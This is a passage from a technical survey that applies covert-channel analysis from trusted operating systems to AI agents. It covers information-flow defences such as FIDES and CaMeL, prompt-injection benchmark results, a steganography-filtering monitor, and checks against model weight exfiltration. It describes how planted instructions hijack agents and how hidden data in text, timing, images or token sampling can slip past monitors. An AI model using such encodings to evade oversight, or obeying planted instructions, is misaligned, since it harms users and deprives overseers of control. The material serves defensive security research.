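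By that rule, reducing the channel to 1 bit per second would require using the secure mode more than 99.8 per cent of the time. That is close to dividing the bus permanently, which limits each processor to its own share even when the others are idle. Gray's method also needs special hardware and deals with only one channel, while fuzzy time slows every timing channel in the system.

### The pump

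Kang and Moskowitz, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, designed a device to address a covert channel in message acknowledgements. A low-level program may send data to a high-level one, but it needs acknowledgements to send reliably, and the high-level program can signal back by varying how long it takes to acknowledge each message.

Moskowitz and Kang illustrate the problem with a payroll system that keeps hours worked at a low level and pay at a high one. The low-level program should not reset the hours until the pay program has read them. If the system blocks all acknowledgements, the low-level program has to guess when to reset them, and some hours may be lost.

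The pump sits between the two programs and holds messages in a buffer. The pump itself acknowledges each message to the low-level program after a random delay. The average delay follows the high-level program's recent average response time, so the low-level program sends messages about as fast as the other can process them. The buffer therefore rarely fills up, and honest programs lose almost no speed.

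A hostile high-level program can still try to signal by letting the buffer fill up, because the pump must then wait for it to take a message. But this raises the average delay and slows later acknowledgements, which leaves fewer opportunities to signal. The random delay has no practical maximum, because the program could otherwise signal clearly by waiting longer than that maximum.

Without these measures, Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity at 1/O, where O is the minimum time for an acknowledgement. With a buffer for n messages, they reduce this limit to

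1/(nO).

If O is 10 milliseconds, a buffer for 100 messages would reduce the limit from 100 bits per second to 1. Kang and Moskowitz derive the limit by considering several ways an attacker might use the pump. Their proof is incomplete because they rely partly on judgement for one of these ways, where the full analysis was too complicated.

### Recording the use of a channel

Developers can also leave a channel open and record its use to deter or catch attackers. The 1985 criteria required systems to be able to record events that might involve a storage channel, but did not require administrators to turn recording on. Gligor notes that making recording optional weakens the deterrent.

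Such records are also hard to interpret. Covert messages use the same operations as ordinary programs, and one operation may serve several channels. A log usually shows which program called an operation and whether it succeeded, but not which internal variable it changed. Gligor describes how attackers can exploit this by spreading a message over several channels so that each appears to carry only a constant stream of 0s or 1s.

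Auditors who detect a transfer generally cannot tell what it contained, because the sender can encrypt the data first, but they may be able to estimate how much was sent. Some timing channels leave no useful record, because logging every memory request would be impractical. Recording is therefore most useful against a slow transfer that continues long enough for someone to notice.

### When capacity misleads

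Capacity describes the rate a channel can sustain over a long message. Moskowitz and Kang warn that it can hide a serious leak if the secret is short. They imagine a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes 1 unit of time, the second 2, the third 4 and so on. Sending n bits takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 units, so the capacity is

C = lim n / (2<sup>n</sup> − 1) = 0 as n → ∞.

Yet the channel delivers four bits perfectly in 15 units. In another of their examples, a channel sends 100 bits in the first unit of time and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, but it could reveal all but 28 bits of a 128-bit key. An attacker could then try the roughly 270 million remaining possibilities on an ordinary computer.

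A channel's capacity can also overstate how quickly it leaks a short message. By Millen's formula for the switch, each reading of Proctor and Neumann's noisy channel, which is 75 per cent accurate, carries up to 0.19 bits. A long, well-encoded message can therefore average one bit for every five or six readings, but the spy who wanted a single yes-or-no answer needed about eighteen.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It defines the leak a system's owners will tolerate with three numbers: the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and how accurately it arrives. For example, the owners of a system that handles six-digit login codes might require that no channel can deliver 20 bits with 90 per cent accuracy before a code expires. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would meet this requirement if codes expired after 30 seconds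 but might fail it if they expired after ten minutes.

The criterion is a framework for which Moskowitz and Kang recommend no particular numbers, though they suggest stricter ones for more sensitive data. They say the pump makes it very difficult to send even a small message quickly, which a low capacity alone would not guarantee.

### Avoiding shared resources by design

Proctor and Neumann object to slowing covert channels down, since a slowed channel still leaks information. They suspect that developers tolerated the remaining channels because they did not know how to remove them, and then assumed that this difficulty also made the channels hard to use.

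They trace most covert channels to the way systems share resources between security levels. Their main example is processor time, which a system can allocate in four ways.

| Allocation | How levels share the processor | Covert channel | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Whichever level needs time gets it | Yes, because lower levels notice when higher ones are busy | Lowest |
| Static | Each level has fixed time slots | None | Unused slots go to waste |
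| Delayed | Higher levels borrow time that lower ones do not need, and lower levels always wait as if someone had borrowed it | None | Everyone waits longer, and higher levels may get no time |
| Manual | Shares change only when people log in, log out or give an instruction | None | The system cannot respond to sudden demand |

Manual allocation avoids a covert channel because a hostile program cannot imitate a person's login. The login has to reach the operating system through a trusted path, which untrusted programs cannot interfere with. If three people are logged in at one level and one at another, the system can divide the processor's time accordingly. This is usually a reasonable guess at what each level needs, though it wastes processor time if the three people are logged in but not working.

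Proctor and Neumann conclude that, even with these methods, a general-purpose processor serving several security levels is still not both practical and secure. They therefore propose distributed systems in which each processor handles only one level. These systems need more hardware, but nobody has to find and measure covert channels inside a processor.

Moskowitz and Kang believe that many practical high-security systems can never completely eliminate covert channels, because they need features such as acknowledgements. Proctor and Neumann concede much of this. They accept that moving data reliably from a low level to a high one without a covert channel requires reserving enough space at the high level for every possible message, which may be too inefficient to be practical. An installation that needs such transfers must either reserve that space or accept a covert channel and slow it as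 much as possible, for example with a pump.

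## Limits on what an agent can send

Proctor and Neumann wanted to design systems without covert channels, while other developers measured and slowed the channels they found. Researchers have tried both approaches with agents. Some track each piece of data inside the agent and stop it from going where it should not. Others filter the agent's outgoing messages and measure how much hidden data still gets through.

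### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity or trust and blocks actions that would send it where its label forbids. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply it to agents in FIDES, a research system from Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data one label that records whether it comes from a trusted source and another that lists who may read it.

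When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything that draws on an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then the people who may read something based on both x and y are

R(x) ∩ R(y).

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

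Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. One rule allows important actions, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced them. Another, much like Liu's rule for memories, allows a message only if every recipient has permission to read all the data that influenced it. The second rule limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it does not prevent the hijacking.

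Under these rules, a simple agent could soon do very little, because everything its model produced after reading one untrusted email would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the main model by storing them in variables. If the user wants the three latest emails posted to Slack, the model can request this by naming the variable, without seeing the text. If the user wants a summary, a second, quarantined model reads the emails. It cannot call tools, and its answer goes into another variable.

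### Answers that hold only a few bits

Sometimes the main model needs information from an email. For example, if the user asks for a calendar event whenever someone proposes a meeting, the model needs to check each email for a proposal. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. Software enforces this restriction as the model generates its answer, so no planted instruction can make it return a sentence instead. An answer with N possible values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits. A hostile email could still make the agent create an unwanted event or miss a real one, but one bit is too little to give the main model new instructions. A policy can therefore let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer even though it came from untrusted text.

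The same limit applies to private data if a policy releases short answers more freely than long ones. But twenty yes-or-no answers could together carry a six-digit login code. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers together still count as a yes-or-no answer, so the labels alone do not show how much has been released. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) add that when such an exception lets a value through, nobody can tell from that run whether it was harmless or a leak.

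Costa and colleagues left this feature off in their experiments because most of the test tasks did not need it. The limit on each answer follows from simple counting, but the experiments do not show how many such answers realistic work would require.

Costa and colleagues tested the rest of FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert it. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers rejected these after inspection.

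Enforcing the security policies reduced the number of tasks completed. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the ordinary agent completed about 84 per cent of tasks without policies and 42 per cent with them, while FIDES completed 50 per cent with them. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, which used the variables more skilfully. Many of the remaining failures were unavoidable under the policy. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

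### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent plan its work before it reads anything untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A special interpreter runs the program, while a quarantined model handles any untrusted text. The interpreter tracks the source of each value and checks every tool call against the policy.

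Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new one. Suppose the program emails a colleague if a report is late and otherwise does nothing. A planted instruction might make it send that email when the report is on time, but could not make it email a stranger. FIDES is more flexible because its main model chooses each step as it goes. The model may read an untrusted variable, but the policy then blocks it from taking important actions.

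A program written in advance has to include every step the task might need. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks occurred because the agent had to see a result before it was clear that another step was needed.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks, with three attempts at each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Some attack runs on CaMeL did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

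| Agent | Model | Attempts completed without an attack, of 48 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise estimates, but the drop was similar with both models. Planning in advance provided much of the security by itself, because in about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

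Randori always enforces its policies, but its planning model can approve the use of particular untrusted data before the agent reads it. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels cannot solve this problem, because the user chose to let the file's contents determine the payment.

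### Leaks that labels miss

FIDES and CaMeL control the data that an agent puts into a message or tool call. An outsider may also learn something from whether the agent acts or the order in which it acts. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not prevent leaks through the order of tool calls, and that timing and network packet length are outside their model.

This weaker guarantee is deliberate. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference property would also cover the agent's choice of actions, but an agent that had read anything secret could then take almost no action with a publicly visible effect. For example, an assistant that had opened the user's inbox could no longer search the public web.

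According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's authors analyse three leaks of this kind themselves:

- A program may contact an outside server only if a private value meets some condition, so the contact reveals the value.
- An error that depends on private data may stop the program before its next visible action.
- A program with access to a clock may learn something from how long an operation takes.

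CaMeL has a strict mode for the first two, in which everything that depends on a private condition inherits that condition's label. Its interpreter deals with the third by not providing a clock, a more drastic version of the VAX security kernel's fuzzy time. This prevents the program from timing anything itself, but the recipient of a message can still note when it arrives.

Garby and colleagues found two further leaks in CaMeL. The first occurs when a private condition makes the program skip a step that would have changed a variable. The unchanged variable reveals something about the condition, but it keeps its public label because CaMeL updates labels only for the steps it runs. Researchers have known about this problem for decades, and it resembles the indirect flows that analysts traced in the code of trusted operating systems.

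The second leak comes from a loop that makes the planning model try again when a program fails. CaMeL does not track labels in this loop, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this risk, but without a formal guarantee. Randori instead tests its program on simulated data until the program works, and only then runs it on the real data.

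Randori is written in LLMbda, a small programming language for which Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference, with a computer-checked proof. Because a language model's answers are partly random, the theorem concerns probabilities. Changing the secret data does not change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A single run can therefore still leak a little information by never ending. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running.

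The AgentDojo results provide little evidence about any of these leaks, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as sending money. An agent could score perfectly and still reveal data through the order or timing of its actions.

### Less supervision and more agents

An agent that cannot complete a task within its policy could ask the user for permission. People who receive too many requests tend to approve them without thinking, so *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats fewer requests as better. The paper's system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the main model the labels and policies that apply, so that the model can account for them when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each action that depends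 on it. An emailed list of ten jobs would then require one request instead of ten.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59 per cent of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks overall. Vouching for a hostile email gives it more power than a single approval would, so fewer requests are an improvement only if people read them more carefully.

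Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. Planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. The user's tasks were easy to protect, however, because an agent can upvote or comment on a post without reading untrusted text.

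*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which checks the agent's code before running it. Private content stays inside a wrapper, and the compiler rejects code that could pass the content to a function that writes files or uses the network. TACIT can use an existing Scala compiler, while CaMeL needs its own interpreter and allows only part of Python. According to Garby and colleagues, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. In the exception, the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted this as obeying the attack.

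These guarantees can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected agents that each used CaMeL and found that one agent could pass untrusted text containing a planted instruction to another as part of a request. The second agent treated the request as coming from its user, so the instruction reached its planning model, which followed it. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, solves this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels on the data.

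Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of trials without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only mean the benchmark's attacks were too weak. They ran every test without data policies, so the results concern hijacking and do not show how well the system keeps private data from leaving.

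Planning in advance appears to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Multi-CaMeL still allows private data to affect which planned branch runs, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave for future work how to confine such signals.

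### A budget for each destination

Metere's monitor is designed for cases where an attacker already controls what the agent writes. It inspects each outgoing message and filters features of text and media that can carry hidden data. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the monitor.

A text message passes through the stages in a fixed order. The monitor first puts the text into a standard form, for example by deleting invisible characters. It then looks for passwords, repeated messages and blocks of data that look random. Later stages rewrite the text to remove patterns in spacing or word choice, and the last ones limit how often and when the agent can send. Before rewriting the text, the monitor estimates how much data the message could hide, so that the estimate reflects what the agent tried to send.

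Each destination has a budget of hidden bits that refills at a steady rate. A suspicious message uses up part of the budget, and when nothing is left, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. If the full budget is B bits and r bits return per hour, then in t hours a destination can receive at most

B + rt

bits, as the monitor counts them. With a budget of 100 bits that regains 1 bit per hour, a 128-bit key would take at least 28 hours, but a six-digit code could leave at once. The thresholds of 1985 applied to each channel separately, whereas this budget covers everything the monitor notices on the way to one destination.

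The limit is only as reliable as the monitor's estimates. For a block of n characters in base64, a common way to write data as text, the monitor counts up to 6n bits. This is a safe upper bound, but it also counts harmless attachments and random identifiers against the budget. Data hidden in a way that the monitor does not recognise would presumably not count at all. An attacker who can read messages at several destinations also gets a separate budget for each one.

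### Measuring what gets through

Metere tested the monitor with fifteen encoders, programs that hide data as an attacker might. Ten used text or the timing of messages, three used images and two used sound. In each trial, an encoder hid a random secret in an ordinary message, the monitor processed the message, and a decoder designed for that encoder tried to recover the secret.

The leakage is the mutual information between each hidden bit X and the bit Y that the decoder recovers:

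I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log<sub>2</sub> [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))].

Here p(x,y) is how often the hidden bit x and the recovered bit y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. A decoder that is always right recovers one bit for each bit hidden, one whose output is unrelated to the hidden bit recovers zero, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time recovers about 0.19 bits, the same as each reading of Proctor and Neumann's noisy channel.

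Counting correct guesses would be simpler than estimating mutual information, but slightly misleading. A decoder that always answers 0 extracts no information, yet in a limited test it might be right 48 per cent of the time. The usual formula for converting accuracy into capacity would then give a leak of about 0.001 bits, whereas mutual information gives exactly zero. In other cases, a small sample tends to make the mutual information estimate too high, so Metere subtracts a standard correction and treats negative results as zero. This could also remove a very faint real signal.

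The main text benchmark had 20 trials for each encoder and setting. With every stage active, the monitor stopped all leakage from all ten encoders. By default, the monitor alters messages only in stages that cannot damage them. These stages completely stopped five encoders, including those that used invisible characters and lookalike letters. Spacing, punctuation, synonyms and base64 still carried all their hidden data, although the monitor flagged every such message. Metere reports an average reduction of 60.2 per cent across eleven channels for the default setting, but the nine results listed separately average 55.6 per cent.

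Timing was harder to control than most text. Rounding send times still let about a fifth of the information through. Sending messages at a fixed pace reduced the measured leakage to zero, but a user waiting for a reply would notice the delay. The encoder in this test sent messages faster than that pace, but longer silences would still be visible unless the monitor filled them with dummy messages, which it does not do by default.

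Fourteen of the fifteen text, timing, image and sound encoders transmitted no information once the monitor was fully active. The other encoder used the average brightness of images, which can still carry up to 3 bits per image after rounding to eight levels.

### Why zero is not a bound

Because capacity is the most that any encoder and decoder could achieve, a test with particular ones gives only a lower limit:

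C ≥ I(X;Y).

If all the tested encoders fail, the test shows only that the capacity is at least zero, which was already certain. Gray made the same point about Hu's measurements of fuzzy time.

In Metere's image tests, with the defence set weaker than its default, the decoder could only guess at data hidden in the lowest bit of each colour value but recovered everything hidden in the second-lowest. A benchmark that tested only the lowest bit would have wrongly shown perfect protection. The default setting defeats both encoders, but Metere acknowledges that data hidden in the third-lowest bit would survive it. Destroying that bit too would alter the picture more visibly.

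The same problem affects word choice. The monitor's fixed rules stopped four encoders based on synonyms, contractions or the passive voice, but Metere notes that no finite set of rules covers every habit of phrasing. Rephrasing the message with a second model could remove more, but the benchmark did not include this step because its output varies and it needs a live model.

The three-bit limit on brightness is stronger evidence because it depends on the number of possible outputs, not on a particular attacker's skill. But it applies only to average brightness, and the rest of the picture can still vary. Adding encoders to the benchmark would make its results more informative but would not establish a limit of this kind.

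### Hidden data in sampled text

For ordinary text, a researcher can calculate a limit if they know which words the model would otherwise have produced. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p<sub>i</sub> to every possible token, and the server usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. An attacker who controls the server could choose tokens that spell out hidden data instead. If the text is to look normal, each token can carry on average about

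H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub> bits.

A choice between two equally likely tokens can carry at most one bit. If one of the tokens has a probability of 99 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.08 bits. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that existing methods come close to this limit.

One proposed check guards against attackers who have taken over a server and want to smuggle out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The server's random choices come from a starting number called a seed. A second, trusted computer runs the same model with the same prompt and seed, and should produce the same tokens. Small differences in arithmetic between machines sometimes change the result, mostly when two tokens are almost tied, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches, and an attacker can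 hide data only within that tolerance.

Rinberg and colleagues report that, with the open model Qwen3-30B, the check cuts the amount an attacker can send by more than 99.5 per cent, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. In their example, copying a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model might have lost much of its value.

The earlier classifier's performance depends heavily on the rule for raising an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied it to sequences of 250 responses and raised an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. With this rule, it raised false alarms on nearly all the honest sequences and missed every attack in which the server did not have the seed. The earlier work had not specified how to combine results over time, so this was only one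 way to use the classifier.

Their own method collects evidence across responses. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The method averages several such scores, each for mismatches of a different severity, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. If conditions stay as they were during calibration, an honest server has at most a 1 per cent chance of triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

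This method caught every attack by a server that did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses. A server that knew the seed could hide data only in near-ties and was harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B, it sent about 0.03 bits per token without triggering an alarm in 250 responses. At that rate, sending a six-digit code takes about 660 tokens and a 128-bit key about 4,200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such checks can slow the theft of a whole model but cannot prevent the theft of small secrets.

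The check would also do little against prompt injection. The trusted computer would receive the same prompt, including the planted instructions, so it would produce the same output, hidden data included. Rinberg and colleagues exclude a similar case, in which the model reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

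## Which steps of the method carry over to agents

Developers of trusted operating systems stated a policy, drew a boundary around the software that enforced it, and listed the attributes that programs shared. They then looked for realistic ways to signal through each attribute, estimated the rates, compared them with a threshold, and recorded the use of the channels they kept. Metere claims that one principle from this tradition still applies to agents, that a claim about a covert channel concerns its capacity and needs a number. But Metere also thinks that the tradition's static analysis does not transfer, because an agent is not a program that anyone can read. That is true of the model, but most of an agent is ordinary software, which people can read.

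### Stating the policy

The 1993 guide contains an objection to applying the method to agents. Under a discretionary policy, users decide who may see their data, and a program that runs for a user has that user's authority. Gligor points out that the operating system then cannot tell whether a program is releasing a file because the user wants it to or because it contains a Trojan horse. The Trojan horse can send the file directly, so there is no point in asking how it might signal covertly. Most assistants seem to follow a discretionary policy, because their users connect apps, approve actions and, with a personal ChatGPT account, can switch off Lockdown Mode.

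The objection has less force if a person can lift the restriction but the program cannot. For Gligor, the purpose of a nondiscretionary policy is to confine programs that may contain Trojan horses, so the policy has to bind the program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets the same condition for agents, requiring that an authorised user, administrator or developer establish the policy and that outside content cannot expand the agent's permissions. Lockdown Mode meets this condition as long as the model cannot turn it off, so the analysis applies to a locked-down chat until someone turns the mode off.

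This makes the switch part of the trusted computing base. Like the login in Proctor and Neumann's manual allocation of processor time, it needs a trusted path that the model cannot imitate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that, even with a trusted path, people may approve a request they do not understand. An analyst who shows that the model cannot operate the switch itself therefore cannot rule out that it will persuade the user to do so.

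A firm policy can also be hard to write, because the permissions an agent needs depend on its task. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, imagine a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but by then its context may contain a stranger's text. Clearing the context would be safe but would lose the work so far.

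Each new policy also changes the list of covert channels. Gligor compares a rule that forbids all communication between two programs with one that allows it in one direction. Some signals that are covert under the first rule are authorised messages under the second. Nobody could repeat the whole search for every user request, but a vendor can state a few rules that hold for every task, such as one forbidding communication between different customers' containers, and analyse the system against those.

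### Leaving the model outside the trusted boundary

Nobody can fully specify what a language model will do. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that many agents nevertheless rely on the model to refuse harmful actions, which makes it a central part of the trusted computing base. If a model blocks 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1 per cent. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences on such a base may be impossible. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, adds that certifying the code an agent writes would cover only part of the agent.

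Covert channel analysis is still possible despite these good reasons to distrust the model. Analysts in the 1980s had no specification of the hostile program either. They assumed that a Trojan horse would do whatever helped it most, and they studied the system that was supposed to contain it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same approach and treats the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted process. Security then depends on the host system, the sandbox, the policy, and a monitor that permits or rejects each action. These components have to withstand any input the model can produce, because the model may attack them too.

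*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that the part of the system's state hidden from an agent cannot affect what the agent does. Each agent has a role and receives only the part of the state that its role may see. If two states look the same to that role, and the agent's random choices are also the same, the agent does the same thing in both. This property resembles noninterference. The proof doesn't require examining the model, because it relies only on the definition of an agent as a function of what it receives. An analyst still has to check the software that selects what each role sees, but can check it against a specification.

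*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) draws a similar boundary, placing the policy engine and sandbox controls inside the trusted computing base and the models, summarisers and classifiers outside it. It concedes that some decisions, such as whether a document is sensitive, may still depend on a classifier. The software will then enforce the classifier's answer even if it is wrong.

*Kairos* (2026) isolates the model, its tools, its memory and any processes it starts as one unit. Their effects can reach the outside only through a few channels, such as files and the network, so the monitor does not need to know whether a tool or a script caused them. However, the design assumes that there are no other channels. Covert channel analysis checks that assumption, and the name lookups in ChatGPT's containers show how the assumption can fail. *Kairos* also treats the connection to the model's provider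 as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Even an honest provider may let customers share a prompt cache, which could act as a covert channel between them.

The boundary also has to be at a level where actions have a clear meaning. Christodorescu and colleagues note that browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and that a policy about clicks makes little sense. They describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks cause. Likewise, an analyst building a shared resource matrix would learn very little from a row for "click" but could find a row for "submit a form" useful.

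### A matrix for the package service

The leak between ChatGPT accounts, which has since been closed, shows how the middle steps of the method can work. OpenAI's policy prohibited containers in different accounts from communicating. The trusted software included the service that supplied the containers' packages. The shared attribute was the property that containers could attach to a stored item. TechRadar's report has enough detail to fill in a small matrix with Kemmerer's marks for modifying (M) and reading (R).

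| Operation | Property on a stored item | Account A's container | Account B's container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a property | M | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read an item's properties | R | Allowed | Allowed |

Either account can write and either can read, which gives four cases to label by Kemmerer's method.

| Writer | Reader | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | S | The sender and receiver are the same |
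| B | B | S | The sender and receiver are the same |
| A | B | P | The policy forbids this communication, and B can read whatever A wrote |
| B | A | P | The policy forbids this communication, and A can read whatever B wrote |

If A is the victim and B the attacker, the stolen email travelled from A to B and the attacker's command from B to A. The command's route also counts as a covert channel, even though the command was not secret. Gligor explains that a policy may protect integrity as well as secrecy, by stopping less trusted sources from influencing more trusted programs. In one example, a low-trust user covertly controls a company's payment program and makes it print cheques "for questionable reasons". Check Point Research likewise called its discovery a "command channel".

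Retiring the package server, as OpenAI did, removed the attribute from the matrix. Withdrawing the containers' permission to attach properties would have removed the M and had the same effect on the channel.

Such a table is easy to fill in after the event, and with only one attribute, there was no indirect reading to trace. The difficult part would have been thinking of properties at all when examining a service meant to deliver software. But the service let users attach properties, so an analyst might have found that operation just by reading the manual.

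*PerMIT* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent's memory before anyone has reported a leak. Its formal model assumes unlimited storage, but real systems have quotas. If the part of the system shielded from untrusted material received an error when the store was full, the error would reveal how much captured material the store held, and an attacker who chose that amount could influence the shielded part. This is much like the disk quota in Millen's account. *PerMIT* therefore requires the system to delete untrusted entries silently when they exceed their quota. Losing those entries without warning seems acceptable. The analysis leaves out timing, so an outsider might still learn something from how long the system takes to respond.

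### Hidden internals and changing features

Outsiders cannot draw up a complete matrix for ChatGPT because they cannot see which attributes its services share. OpenAI's help pages contain far less technical detail than the manuals that proved inadequate for Secure Xenix. Researchers can still test for a particular leak, as Check Point did, but they cannot show that they have found every leak.

OpenAI has the source code, so it could do the analysis itself. It could also let outside evaluators repeat part of the search on test cases they choose, as Gligor expected of developers seeking a high rating. No vendor appears to have published such an analysis of an assistant.

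Even a vendor would struggle to keep the analysis up to date. OpenAI added or withdrew several ChatGPT features between February and October 2026. An analysis that took as long as the manual one of Secure Xenix's code would describe an outdated version of the product.

Kemmerer meant developers to extend a matrix as they designed the system. A team adding a feature could declare which shared attributes it reads and modifies, and a program could then recalculate the indirect readings. The program would miss any attribute that the team overlooked, but the team would not have to rebuild the matrix for every release.

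*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would make the matrix smaller. Before an agent starts, it must declare the files, websites and tools it needs, and the system creates interfaces only for those. An agent that has not declared network access has no network function to call. Covert channels could still remain, because an agent might signal through the frequency of its calls, the size of its outputs, differences in timing or even the presence of an interface. The paper proposes reducing these signals with padding, pacing and fixed shares of processor time. It leaves much of the engineering open, so it does not yet show how much channel capacity would remain or how much slower an agent would run.

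### From a possible channel to a rate

Analysts of operating systems could drop a potential channel if they found no realistic way for two programs to use it, but this is harder to justify with agents. Kemmerer thought finding a way to start and synchronise the communication took imagination. In the package service attack, an instruction in the planted prompt solved this problem by having ChatGPT check the store during its next reply. Models often ignore planted instructions, so many potential channels would work poorly. But an analyst who drops a channel for that reason is again relying on the model, this time to ignore the instructions.

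Channel rates are easiest to estimate for the software around the model. A vendor can time the operations on a test machine with no other users and apply Millen's formula or Tsai and Gligor's. An outsider measuring a shared cloud service cannot control its load or hardware, so others may be unable to repeat the results.

The model's permitted output poses a different problem, because it has to be wide enough for useful language. *L3M* (2026) limits it by dividing a project between two agents. A private agent can read the project's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent can search for papers but cannot see the code. They communicate only by mail. If the system pads everything the private agent sends to a fixed length of k bytes, then

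I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here S is the source code, M is what the private agent sends, E is everything the researcher sends out, and Z is public information. The researcher learns about the code only from M, so its outgoing traffic cannot reveal more about the code than M does. M can reveal at most 8k bits because it is k bytes long. The padding is necessary because a varying length would also carry information.

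This limit holds for any model, however hostile, as long as mail is the only connection, but it is not very low. The example request in *L3M*, "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", has 49 characters. Padding it to 64 bytes gives a limit of 512 bits, the size of the encryption key in Millen's example. If the private agent could only choose from 1,000 prepared topics, the limit would be about 10 bits, but the agent could not ask about anything else.

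A defender can also restrict who receives the text instead of how much information it can carry. The FIDES rule allows a message only if every recipient is already permitted to read all the data that influenced it, so the message's capacity does not matter for secrecy. This works well inside a team but does not help an agent that has to write to strangers.

### Is bits per second the right unit?

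The thresholds of 1985 are in bits per second, which suited programs that could keep signalling all day. An agent may send only a few messages. If it sends one 64-byte question a day, its average rate is

512 / 86,400 ≈ 0.006 bits per second.

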